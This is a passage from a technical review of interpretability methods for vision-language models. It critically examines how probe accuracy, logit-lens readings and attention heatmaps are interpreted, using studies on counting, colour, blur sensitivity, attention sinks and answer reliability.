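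The gap is large, and mismatched scoring doesn't explain it. But Liang and colleagues also trained probes on copies of the models with random weights, and these probes scored between 0.475 and 0.546, higher than any trained model's own answers. The random-weight copies have learned no geometry, so these scores can't be evidence of knowledge that a model fails to express. The coordinates in the prompt largely determine the relation, and a nonlinear classifier trained on the raw numbers scored 0.697. Much of the gap therefore reflects what a trained classifier can extract from almost any transformed copy of the input.

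Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, compares two quantities that are much less alike. He blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{VSI} = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{p_{\text{blur}}(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ with the clear picture and $p_{\text{blur}}(v)$ its probability with the blurred one. If "yes" drops from 90 to 80 per cent and "no" rises from 10 to 20, the index is about 0.04. Across six VLMs and three benchmarks, between 40 and 97 per cent of items had an index below 0.05.

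Zhang then took 83 items on which one of the models, Qwen3-VL, was this insensitive. Linear probes on each model's vision encoder distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones with 72 to 79 per cent accuracy, but the blur changed the models' top answer on only 2 to 11 per cent of the items. Zhang subtracted the second figure from the first and reported a gap of 66 to 71 percentage points.

The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's answer-change rate is hard to interpret. A probe that guesses is right 50 per cent of the time, and a model that ignores the blur never changes its answer, so the gap could be 0.5 even if the encoder retained no trace of the blur. The probe also detects blur, which the questions don't ask about. If the banana still looks blue through the blur, the model should give the same answer. Lower sensitivity did go with more errors on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no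 questions about which objects are in a picture. Qwen3-VL was right on 89.5 per cent of the fifth of items where it was least sensitive and on all of the fifth where it was most sensitive. On another benchmark, the relationship was reversed. A fairer test would edit the region so that the correct answer changes, and compare the model's answers with a probe for the property the question asks about.

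Even when a probe and a model are tested on the same examples, their overall accuracies don't show how often the probe is right when the model is wrong. Suppose the probe is right on 800 of 1,000 pictures and the model on 600. The probe must then be right on at least 200 of the model's 400 errors, and could be right on all 400. If the question is yes/no, random guessing would also be right on about 200 of those errors. Studies that make claims about the model's errors should report the probe's accuracy on them and the accuracy expected from guessing.

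### The logit lens

One way to avoid giving the probe an unfair advantage is to use a readout that has no training on the task, such as the logit lens. For the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, it gives

$$P_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(E\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{\ell})\big)$$

where $E$ is the model's own output matrix and Norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it.

The logit lens is informative only if the earlier layer stores information in the same coordinates that the output matrix reads. The residual stream gives some reason to expect this, but nothing guarantees it. Suppose the output matrix reads a positive number as "blue" and a negative one as "yellow", while layer 10 stores blue as −3. If a later layer adds 6 when it receives −3, the model ends at 3 and correctly answers "blue", but the lens would show "yellow" at layer 10. A lens reading can therefore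 be consistently wrong as well as uninformative. Researchers can train a translation into the final coordinates for each layer, but the lens then becomes a kind of probe and needs the same controls.

In vision-language models, the method is mainly used on image tokens. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo and colleagues applied it to LLaVA 1.5 and found that words describing parts of the picture appeared at the matching image tokens in the middle-to-late layers. On a patterned sweater, for instance, the lens showed fragments such as "diam", presumably from "diamond". This surprised them because LLaVA isn't trained to predict the next word at image positions, as ordinary language models are at every position, and that training is what pushes a model's states towards word directions. The adapter's output vectors also don't correspond to meaningful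 words.

They measured this on 170 photographs containing fairly large objects. In the best layer for each image, the top word matched the object's category at an average of 23.7 per cent of the object's token positions. The figure for Qwen2-VL-2B, on 253 images, was 6.5 per cent. Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises both figures somewhat, but they are far above chance for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Even so, the lens did not show the right category at most object tokens.

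A word that appears in the lens may play no part in the model's answer. For one picture of apples, the lens showed numbers at background tokens, which may have been a count of the apples. When Neo and colleagues ablated those tokens, neither the model's description nor the numbers in the lens changed. They suggest such readings may be artefacts of the language model's processing.

How well the method works seems to depend heavily on the model. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that lens maps often work poorly on newer VLMs such as Qwen2.5-VL, and attributes this to visual information spreading from image tokens into text tokens. But Veikherman and colleagues got useful readings from the same model by comparing the ranks of words. Suppose that at a banana token "blue" ranks 400th among all words, "yellow" 900th, "red" 1,500th and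 "green" 2,000th. A map of top words would show none of them, but "blue" still outranks the other colours. At every layer, their method, VELens, scores a colour by the share of competing colours it outranks and combines the scores from all of the object's tokens. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each layer. Combined with a separate probe for the object, VELens distinguished examples with the right evidence from those without it, with an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6 and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL.

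They used it to split the models' errors about colour, material and shape into two groups, depending on whether the visual evidence was present in the hidden states. They estimate that it was present but unused in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. Since the probe makes mistakes too, they also derive a lower bound on the true share $\mu$:

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(M = 0)}{P(M_{-} = 0)}$$

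Both probabilities concern only the model's errors. $M = 0$ means that the probe finds no evidence, and $M_{-} = 0$ means that it finds none after the researchers make the evidence harder to see, for example by blurring the object. Suppose, for illustration, that the probe finds nothing in 20 per cent of errors before blurring and 95 per cent after. If the probe would also find nothing in at least 95 per cent of cases where the evidence is absent, those cases can make up at most 20/95, or 21 per cent, of the errors, so at least 79 per cent must have contained the evidence. The actual lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen.

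This is more careful than most work of its kind, but the conclusion depends on the "if". A model's states might identify a fire engine without containing its colour, and the lens might still favour "red" because fire engines are usually red. Blurring the fire engine would hide what it is, so the probe would find no evidence in the blurred picture but would wrongly find some in the original, making the bound too high. VELens also gets the object's location from human annotations, whereas the model has to find the object itself. If the model picks out the wrong car, the resulting error can therefore count as "unused evidence".

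Veikherman and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by increasing attention to the object's region. This worked twice as often when VELens had found evidence as when it hadn't. The result supports their interpretation, although large, clear objects may be easier both to detect and to correct.

### Counting repeated actions

Counting is a popular way to test the gap between a probe and the model's own answer, because the right answer is exact and VLMs are often bad at it. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 42,233 clips, each showing 1 to 20 complete repetitions of an action. About 32,000 are cut from exercise videos. The other 10,000 are simple animations, such as a flashing disc or a swinging pendulum, and all last four seconds so that their length doesn't reveal the count.

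They tested seven general-purpose models and probed the two strongest, Cosmos-Reason2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. For each clip, they took the final-layer state at the last prompt position, which is the input to the output layer. They trained a linear classifier on these states from 1,000 labelled clips to choose among the 20 counts. Clips from the same exercise video never appeared in both training and test data. The table gives the average error in repetitions and, for comparison, the error from always answering 10, which can be calculated because the clips are balanced across the 20 counts.

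| Clips | Cosmos answer | Cosmos probe | Qwen answer | Qwen probe | Always 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, all | 3.91 | 2.49 | 7.88 | 3.05 | 5.00 |
| Exercise, 1–6 repetitions | 1.91 | 1.62 | 2.45 | 2.27 | 6.50 |
| Exercise, 7–13 | 3.20 | 2.99 | 6.97 | 3.23 | 1.71 |
| Exercise, 14–20 | 6.35 | 2.75 | 13.43 | 3.54 | 7.00 |
| Animations, all | 7.75 | 0.62 | 7.77 | 0.59 | 5.00 |

The probes do much better than the models at high counts and only slightly better at low ones. They have clearly learned something from the states, since a Cosmos probe trained on shuffled labels had an error of 6.57. But the last column shows how much a classifier can gain just from knowing the range of answers. Always answering 10 beats Qwen's answers overall, and the prompt didn't tell the models that every count was between 1 and 20.

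Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that the failure must occur when the model turns its internal state into an answer. Like the probe, the output layer is a linear map (after normalisation) and receives the same state, so the probe has no more capacity than the output layer. They argue that any count the probe recovers is also available to the output layer.

The premise about capacity is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The output matrix is one fixed map that has to serve every task the model performs, while the probe's weights are fitted to 1,000 labelled examples of this one task. The probe's success shows that some linear map can recover the count, but it doesn't follow that the model's own map should have been able to. By the same reasoning, the output layer would be at fault for failing to express every property that a linear probe can find in the final state, including properties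 unrelated to the question. An equally good account of the result is that earlier layers never encoded the count in the directions that the output matrix uses to score number words. Khoshnoodi and Bargal neither refitted the output layer nor intervened on the states, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts.

The results for earlier layers also make it less clear that the model computes the count. The Cosmos probe's error on exercise clips was already 2.91 after the first of 36 layers, compared with 2.49 after the last. After one layer, the last position has received little more than weighted averages of the video tokens, yet the probe is already more accurate than the model's final answer. Most of the signal in Cosmos must therefore come from the vision encoder or from simple properties of the input. Clip length may be one such property, but it explains only part of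 the result. When each error is divided by the true count, a predictor using length alone had an error of 0.57, compared with 0.30 for the probe. The evidence for computation inside the language model is stronger for Qwen, where the probe's error fell from 4.09 after the first layer to 2.97 halfway through.

The animations remove length and scenery as clues, but the models receive too few frames to show high counts accurately. At the study's stated settings, both models receive about 16 frames from a four-second clip. Sixteen evenly spaced frames can't faithfully show more than eight cycles, and a disc that flashes 20 times may appear to flash about four times, so a low answer could accurately describe what the model received. The probes were still within one of the true count on more than 91 per cent of clips with 14 to 20 repetitions. They may have learned from labelled examples which misleading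 pattern of frames goes with each count, but we wouldn't expect a model to answer from such patterns when asked to count. The gap is still large on clips with one to six repetitions, which avoid this problem. The probes were within one of the true count on 92 to 94 per cent of these clips, and the models on 54 to 58 per cent.

### Counting objects in pictures

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) studied still pictures containing one to nine objects. The researchers made four datasets of 1,170 images each, varying the objects' colours and shapes, and added an existing set of photographs. They trained probes on the activations of four VLMs at the last text position. One probe predicted the true count, a second predicted the model's own answer, and a third predicted whether that answer was wrong. Every type of count probe generally exceeded an F1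 of 80 per cent, except one that put the count on a single straight scale. The scores for Qwen3-VL-8B were almost perfect, while the model's own accuracy on the four datasets ranged from 67 to 92 per cent.

Probes for the true count levelled off at earlier layers, while probes for the model's answer peaked near the last layer. The paper takes this as a sign that the model encodes the correct count well before it forms an answer. It also treats successful error detection as evidence that the model often encodes the correct count even when its answer is wrong. This second inference is weak because, if a model usually fails on crowded pictures, a probe can predict its errors by detecting crowding, without access to the exact count.

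For their claim of misalignment, El-Shangiti and colleagues compared the directions that the first two probes rely on. They extracted the $k$ main directions from each probe's weights, stored them as the columns of $U_{\text{true}}$ and $U_{\text{answer}}$, and calculated

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\big(U_{\text{true}}^{\top}U_{\text{answer}}\big)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. The result is 1 if both probes use the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are orthogonal. It was low, especially for the nonlinear probes, even when the two probes worked best at nearby layers. But two probes trained on identical labels from different random starts may also rely on different directions. With only 936 training images per dataset and thousands of numbers in the larger models' hidden states, many sets of weights can fit equally well. The overlap between two such probes is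 the baseline needed here.

They also pushed hidden states in one model, InternVL2-1B, along the direction from the probe's weights for the model's answer to those for the true count. Accuracy on one dataset rose from about 27 to 46 per cent, while random pushes didn't help. The probe's direction can therefore influence the answer, which decodability alone wouldn't show. But the researchers needed the true count to choose the direction, so the result shows only that the model responds when someone supplies the right answer in this form, not whether it had that answer beforehand.

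### Other explanations for a gap

Several other things can produce a gap, and each suggests its own test.

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Only the probe had labelled examples | Give the model the same examples, by fine-tuning or in the prompt |
| The model favours some answer words whatever the input | Measure that preference without the content and correct for it |
| The prompt format is a poor fit | Vary the wording and the form of the answer |
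| The property has no ready name | Compare nameable and unnameable items that probes read equally well |
| The output layer doesn't read the relevant direction | Retrain only its rows for the answer words |

To test the first explanation, Liang and colleagues gave three models and their probes the same 400 labelled pairs. They trained the models with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a network. With this equal supervision, the scores for the models' own answers rose from 0.089–0.141 to 0.637–0.699, slightly above the frozen probes' 0.611–0.627. Liang and colleagues point out that LoRA can also change the hidden states, so the result doesn't prove that the information was already there and the models only had to learn to use it in their answers. Four worked examples in the prompt helped much less, raising one model's score from 0.089 to 0.138.

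Their correction for label preference is also easy to apply to VLMs. Suppose a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.3 for our banana, but 0.8 and 0.1 when the prompt contains no picture. Dividing the first pair by the second gives 0.75 for "yellow" and 3 for "blue", so the corrected answer is "blue". Label preference was sometimes extreme in the geometry task, where Mistral-7B chose "coincident" for 99.8 per cent of pairs. Calibrating with prompts that contained no geometry raised the models' scores from a range of 0.028–0.344 to 0.142–0.380, but they were still 0.345 to 0.562 below the probes' scores, so label preference explained only part of the gap. It may matter in *RepProbe* too, where the number 10 made up 13.7 per cent of answers. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared the words "one" to "twenty" instead, each model favoured a single word, "fifteen" for Qwen and "eighteen"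 for Cosmos.

Prompt format can greatly change the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's own, so a gap measured with a single prompt depends partly on that prompt. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), a study of counting in text-only models, lists baseline scores from 0.1 to 38.8 per cent for an unmodified Qwen3-8B under several protocols, which differ in prompt wrapping, answer length or sample size. El-Shangiti and colleagues told InternVL2-4B that its answer was definitely wrong and asked again, for every picture, which raised its accuracy on one dataset from 34.6 to 50.9 per cent. The same treatment lowered InternVL2-1B's accuracy from 26.5 to 23.5 per cent.

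*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a vision-specific explanation. It reports that VLMs do much better on things that have names than on things that don't, even when probes can recover enough information for both. A model that can label two shapes "triangle" can match them by comparing words, but it can't do this for two squiggles that have no name. This could explain some of the gap Fu and colleagues found, and the problem would then lie in how the language model compares visual details, well before the output layer.

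Garcia's study examines the output layer. Linear probes recovered counts from intermediate layers almost perfectly, but the directions they used were nearly orthogonal to the output matrix's rows for the digits, with cosines no larger than 0.032. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the two sets of directions are effectively unrelated. Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 13.7 to 60.7 per cent when it had to choose among those digits, but fell from 7.2 per cent to zero when it could write freely. Training small additions to the attention layers instead gave 83.1 per cent in free generation.

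At least in that text-only model, the output layer was part of the problem, but changing it alone didn't produce correct answers in ordinary use. Khoshnoodi and Bargal's claim should be tested the same way, by refitting only the output-layer rows for the number words on the 1,000 labelled clips and checking whether the model can then report the count.

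## Reading attention maps

Researchers also try to explain a model's answer by displaying its attention weights over the picture as a heatmap. The heatmap shows how some of the model's attention heads divided their weight among positions, usually after the researcher has averaged and rescaled the numbers. If it highlights a banana and the model wrongly answers "yellow", the map alone doesn't show that the model found the banana and then ignored its colour.

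### From weights to a heatmap

To make a heatmap, a researcher picks a text position, a layer and a head, and takes the attention weight from that position to each image token. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, which form a 24-by-24 grid. The researcher arranges the weights on this grid, stretches it to the size of the picture and colours the highest values red. The 7B version has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every text position has 1,024 maps. Published figures usually show an average of some of them.

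The text position is easy to get wrong. The model computes the first answer token at the last position of the prompt, so a map meant to explain that token should use the attention weights at that position. The weights at the word "blue" are used to compute the next token. Averaging over a whole sentence mixes the weights used to compute "blue" with those used to compute "the" and "is".

Averaging over heads hides how many of them contributed. If one head in 32 gives the banana 64 per cent of its attention weight and the others give it nothing, the average is 2 per cent. Most heatmaps are then rescaled so that the brightest patch is red, which may make the banana look like the centre of the whole layer's attention. Rescaling also makes the map look the same whether the whole picture received 60 per cent of the weight or 3 per cent.

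Total attention to the image and attention per image token can give opposite impressions. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports attention per token, relative to the average over the whole input. Suppose 576 image tokens share 60 per cent of the weight and 50 text tokens share 40 per cent. The image gets most of the attention, but each image token gets only 0.65 times the average, while each text token gets 5 times.

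A map from one layer also misses indirect routes. In the toy model described earlier, information about colour reaches the last position through the word "colour". The last position never attends to the banana token, so its map is blank there in all three layers, even though the banana determines the answer. Zhang and colleagues found a similar route in LLaVA models in their blocking experiments. So a blank region in the map for an answer doesn't show that the model ignored that part of the picture.

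Attention rollout is a method for tracing such routes. It averages each layer's heads into one matrix $A_\ell$, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent what every position keeps from the layer before, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2 \hat{A}_1, \qquad \hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I)$$

For the last position of the toy model, rollout assigns 6 per cent to the banana token, so it detects the route from the banana. But it assigns 69 per cent to the start marker, which always holds 0 and contributes nothing.

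### Large weights on small vectors

Rollout fails in this example because it ignores the vectors that the weights multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring both. They take a token's contribution to a head's output to be the length of its weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens:

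| Token | Weight | Vector $f(x)$ | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Banana | 0.2 | (3, 4) | 5 | 1.0 |

A heatmap would show the background four times as bright as the banana, but the banana supplies 71 per cent of the output.

Kobayashi and colleagues found many cases in BERT where a large attention weight fell on a short vector and so contributed little. Earlier work had reported that BERT's heads put large weights on the separator marker at the end of each passage, and that changing these weights had no effect on its predictions. Across 992 passages from Wikipedia, the separators' vectors were short where their weights were large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Weight apparently went to the separator when a head had nothing to retrieve. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and vector lengths typically varied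 by about 22 per cent around their mean. Weights are therefore a fair rough guide to how much ordinary words contribute, but a very bad guide for separators.

The length of a contribution can also be misleading, because two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel. Nor does it show what information the head has moved or whether any later layer uses it.

### The dispute over text classifiers

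The best-known argument about attention as explanation began with much simpler models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer averages these states, and a classifier uses the average to decide, for example, whether a film review is positive.

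"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether words with large attention weights also matter by other measures, as they should if the weights explain a decision. One measure was the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. The other was the change in the output when the word is left out. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For the recurrent networks, the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. These two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, so the disagreement wasn't just noise in the measures.

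Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would give the same output. One negative review contained the words "what a waste of time", and the network put much of its weight on "waste". They found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed that probability by a median of 0.006. They argued that if two very different heatmaps go with the same prediction, readers can't rely on either to show which word was responsible.

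This is likely because the hidden states in a recurrent network already contain information about neighbouring words, so the weight on the state at "was" doesn't measure attention to that word alone. Attention and gradients agreed much better in a simpler model that encodes each word separately, with averages between 0.48 and 0.84. Image tokens in a VLM are more like the recurrent states, because the token at a bright patch on the tabletop may carry information about the banana.

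In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention weights more directly by removing them from trained classifiers and checking whether the decision changed. Larger weights tended to affect the decision more, but the relationship was noisy, and ranking weights by their gradients often predicted their effects better than ranking them by size.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace, who had searched for alternative weights separately for each text while holding the rest of the network fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought a fair alternative should be a complete model that works for the whole dataset. They trained one to match the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. The further attention can move before the predictions suffer, the stronger Jain and Wallace's case.

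They then gave a simple network the attention weights from these adversarial models as a fixed guide to which words matter. These weights helped the network less than weights learned through ordinary training, which suggests that ordinary training had put weight on informative words. The adversarial models could reproduce the original model's predictions, but their attention had lost some of what the original had learned about the data.

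Later work suggests that how much attention weights matter depends on the task and on how the model was trained. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the adversarial training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and could not produce different attention distributions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that alternative weights were harder to find in classifiers that also learned to predict masked words. On one dataset, shuffling the weights lowered the ordinary classifier's score by 14.1 points and that of the classifier with the extra training by 66.0 points.

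### Changing attention in language models

Those classifiers all had a single attention layer. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) ran a similar test on text models that, like VLMs, have many layers and generate one token at a time. They asked whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model keep track of context because it attends to them. They added a constant of up to 2 to these tokens' attention scores before the softmax in every head and layer. With the largest constant, the mean attention weight on such tokens five positions back rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

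The extra attention did little good. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.53 at long ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.03 points, but that figure is based on only two runs.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing without driving it. Their null results support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Adding 2 to an attention score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so a 16 to 24 per cent rise in attention is surprisingly small. They also didn't verify any rise at the longer distances, where most of the null results occurred. Changing every head at once may have helped some heads and harmed others.

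Their other main argument conflicts with their own figures. They measured how fast attention falls with distance and how often a model ranked the right name above three distractors, and concluded that the first doesn't predict the second. By 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 82 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 90 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials at that distance and LLaMA in 58.5 per cent, so the model whose attention fell less also did better. Two models are too few to establish a relationship either way. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that giving a class of tokens more weight throughout a model need not make the model better at using context.

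### Attention sinks in pictures

VLM heatmaps often contain bright patches in odd places, such as an empty corner of the sky. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed in *See What You Are Told* that these patches stay in the same place in LLaVA-1.5 whichever word the map is for. They call the patches visual attention sinks because they resemble tokens in text models, such as the start marker, that draw a lot of attention but pass on little information.

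The sinks have a recognisable signature. A few fixed positions in their hidden states, the sink dimensions, hold extremely large numbers. For LLaVA-1.5-7B these are dimensions 1,415 and 2,533 of 4,096, and the start marker has large values in the same two. Kang and colleagues score each token by

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k^2}}$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of sink dimensions and $n$ is the length of the hidden state $x$. An ordinary number in the state scores around 1. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if it scores at least 20, which means that a single number out of 4,096 supplies about a tenth of the state's squared length. The dimensions come from the underlying language model, so researchers have to identify them again for each model family.

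When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, which mostly lie in the background, performance hardly changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a large drop. The sinks also contributed little by Kobayashi and colleagues' measure. Both results suggest that a red patch over a sink is almost no evidence of where the answer came from. Sinks also appear in the late layers of an audio-visual model, so this check applies beyond images.

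Liu and colleagues explain stray bright patches differently. They think the vision encoder gives similar vectors to patches with textures or edges like those of the relevant object, so these patches draw similar attention. They replace any patch more than ten times as bright as all its neighbours with the neighbours' average. This also removes isolated sinks, but would miss two adjacent ones. Asking about something else in the same picture can distinguish the two explanations. A sink should stay bright, while a patch that merely resembles the banana should fade when the question is about the table.

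The attention weight on sinks is useful, even though little information comes from them. Kang and colleagues moved 60 per cent of this weight to other image tokens. In heads that already concentrated on relevant parts of the picture, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 84.8 to 85.9 per cent. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. Putting weight on sinks presumably keeps a head from disrupting the output when it has nothing to add. The difference between changing selected heads and changing all of them may also help to explain Dangal and Shakya's results, since they changed every head.

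### Attending to the evidence and answering wrongly

Once a map is free of sinks, it can be compared with the region that contains the answer. Liu and colleagues did this using a dataset where people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each question. Early layers gave image tokens little weight and showed no clear pattern. Deeper layers, roughly 16 to 26 in their LLaVA-1.5 examples, concentrated on small regions that tended to match the boxes. This held across several model families, including on questions that the models got wrong. In one example, the deep layers attended to the right part of the image while the model made up a product name, probably because the words often occur together in text.

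Liu and colleagues call this "seeing but not believing" and conclude that the models perceived the evidence but failed to use it. The maps show only that the models attended to where the evidence was. An attention head can attend to a label even when the label's text can't be decoded from the vectors the head retrieves. Showing that the models had read the label would have required a probe for its text, with the controls described earlier.

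They also used the maps to improve the answers. They picked the layers whose attention best matched the boxes on about 100 examples, used those layers' maps to highlight regions of new pictures, and asked the model again. Accuracy rose in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training, so the maps evidently pointed to useful regions. But the vision encoder also processes the highlighted picture, and may extract details it missed in the original. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model already had the right information when it gave its first answer.

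### Sharp attention and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between how sharp or compact an attention map is and whether the answer is correct. Some researchers and designers treat a sharp, compact map as a sign that the answer is trustworthy. The study covered LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. The researchers averaged the attention weights over heads and answer tokens and rescaled them to sum to one over the image. They then measured each map's entropy, which is high when attention is spread out, and counted its separate bright regions. On 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of regions. The confidence intervals exclude any correlation stronger than about 0.05.

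The patches that received the most attention still mattered to the answers. Masking the top 30 per cent lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues don't report what happens when a random 30 per cent of patches are masked, so some of this loss may come from hiding a large part of the picture. Kang and colleagues' comparison with random tokens is better evidence that the choice of patches matters.

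Mann and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states to predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The table gives the AUROC of several predictors on POPE's yes/no questions.

| Predictor of a correct answer | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability the model gives its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
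| Hidden-state probe, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The first and last rows differ in training as well as in the source of the signal, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the shape measures had no training. When Mann and colleagues trained a network on LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers, it reached 0.725. Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but a person wouldn't notice it by looking for a sharp spot.

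The probe's score also needs a baseline. Qwen2-VL answered 87.4 per cent of these questions correctly. If the object is present in half of the pictures and every error is a wrong "yes", a probe that detects only whether the model is about to say "yes" would have an AUROC of 0.71 for correctness. The test set, a fifth of the 1,000 questions, contains only about 25 of Qwen2-VL's errors, so the difference between 0.95 and 0.97 could easily be due to chance.

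*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations and masking results as *Where Reliability Lives*, but the two papers should count as one study rather than a finding and its replication. They share a code repository, the 3,090 questions and all seven authors of the latter paper, with two more on the former. There are also problems in the reporting. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* gives the probe's scores on a set of 90 open-ended questions as 0.956, 0.738 and 0.971. These are exactly the POPE scores for all three models, which is hard to believe of two such different benchmarks. One ablation result for Qwen2-VL is 60 per cent in one paper and 65 in the other, though both describe it as a gain of 5 points over 55.

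If we accept the main findings, they are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. Suppose a model's deep layers attend to the right region for almost every question. Hiding that region will cause errors because the model depends on the information there. But attention to the region can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it occurs with both. A later mistake, such as misreading the label or favouring a familiar phrase, may leave a trace in the hidden states that a probe can detect.

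Mann and colleagues' measures also describe only how compact the attention is, not whether it falls in the right place. How compact it should be may depend on the question. A question about a dog's collar requires attention to a small region, while "Is this a rainy day?" can be answered from the whole scene. In their examples, LLaVA sometimes attended sharply to the right object but answered wrongly, and sometimes answered correctly with scattered attention, mostly on questions about the scene. Pooling all the questions could therefore hide a relationship between compactness and accuracy that is positive for some questions and negative for others. Calculating the correlation separately for each type of question would test this.

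### The picture's share of attention

Mann and colleagues rescaled the maps to sum to one, which removes the picture's total share of attention. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) tested whether this share predicts which source a model follows when picture and text conflict. They gave four open VLMs 2,000 questions about photographs, each with a written document that contradicted the picture. At the last prompt position, they added up the attention on the picture and the text after it, then calculated the picture's share of that total. They left out everything before the picture because it often contains attention sinks.

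When the picture received a low share of attention, the answer tended to follow the text. The share averaged over layers predicted this with an AUROC of 0.69 for InternVL3, 0.71 for LLaVA-1.6, and 0.77 for both Qwen2-VL and a small LLaVA model. This doesn't conflict with Mann and colleagues' null result, because they tested whether the shape of the map, rather than the total share, predicted correct answers to ordinary questions.

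Basavaraj and Chandel call the relationship correlational and draw no causal conclusion. Document length is a possible confounder, because a longer text has more tokens to attend to, which could lower the picture's share, and it may also be more persuasive. Attention sinks inside the picture still count towards its share, so the share may partly measure attention weight that the model doesn't use.

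Answers that match the text don't always come from it, either. Basavaraj and Chandel paired each conflict with its mirror image. If one had a picture of a blue bus and a document describing it as green, the other had a picture of a green bus and a document describing it as blue. A model that follows the text should answer "green" and then "blue". But in 28 to 41 per cent of pairs, the models gave the same answer both times, presumably because they favoured that answer regardless of the source. In LLaVA-1.6, such pairs were about as common as pairs in which it followed the text twice. A more informative test would exclude the same-answer pairs and check whether the picture's share still predicts the answer.

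The same data show why a change in attention is hard to interpret by itself. In three of the four models, the share of attention on the picture rose slightly, mainly in the last third of the layers, when a false document replaced a correct one. Yet these three models changed between 35 per cent (InternVL3) and 62 per cent (LLaVA-1.6) of the answers they had got right with the correct document.

### What an attention map can support

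The safest conclusions from an attention map are about individual heads. If a head gives a position almost no weight, it moves almost nothing directly from that position, unless the position's value vector is very large. Information from the position may still arrive through another head or another token. If the weight is large, the head could have moved information from that position, and the size of the weighted value vector is a better guide to how much than the weight alone. The map doesn't show what the information was or whether the answer depended on it.

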